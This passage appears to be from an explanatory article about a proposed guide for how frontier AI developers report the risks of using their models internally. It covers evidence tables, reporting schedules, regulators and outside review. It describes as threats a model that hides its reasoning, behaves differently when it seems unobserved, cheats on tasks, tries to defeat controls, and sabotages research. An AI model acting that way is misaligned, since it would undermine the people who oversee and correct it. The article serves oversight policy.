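| The model | Scores on software and AI research tasks, ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved, cheating on tasks | Permissions, monitoring, results when it tries to defeat the controls |
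| An insider | Help the model gives beyond what public models offer, resistance to jailbreaks | Background checks, past security violations | Number of people with each kind of access, logging |

Either threat could lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, a catastrophic attack or the theft of the model's parameters. The developer uses the evidence to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken as models improve. A company that now relies on its model being unable to sabotage anything will eventually have to show that the model wouldn't try, or that somebody would catch it.

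Under the guide, a developer would write a full report when it starts to use a system riskier than anything it has released, and update it within 14 days if the safety argument no longer holds. The quarterly report would catch small changes that add up. Developers would have to present the strongest objections to their own conclusions and, if they left out any of the listed evidence, explain why. METR gave such an explanation for GPT-5 when it stated that the model's limited abilities as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary.

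One report could serve several regulators because the facts don't change from one regulator to the next. The number of employees who can copy a model's parameters is the same whether the company reports it to the EU or New York, and so is the share of known bad behaviour that its monitoring software catches. State officials could also compare companies more easily if they all gave their answers in the same order.

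Companies could leave out useful detail if they wrote the shared report to suit the least demanding law. California requires only a summary, whereas the EU's AI Office expects a detailed account of the tests. The guide avoids this problem by starting from the stricter requirements, with a technical annex for prompts, scaffolding and scoring rules. For biology, it refers developers to STREAM instead of including its own questions. Information about defences against insiders would go into a confidential annex because it could help someone plan a theft.

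Some detail may still be lost because the guide doesn't require every item on its lists. One company could report how often its monitoring fails and another only that it has monitoring. The comparison with public AI also allows the ratchet effect that STREAM warns about. Regulators could address both problems by making a few figures compulsory and asking for an absolute limit on risk as well as a comparison.

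Outside review would help too. METR has reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report, both listed in the references of *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Anthropic had published that risk report, but the summaries that developers send to the states are confidential, so a reviewer like METR would need the developer's permission to read them.
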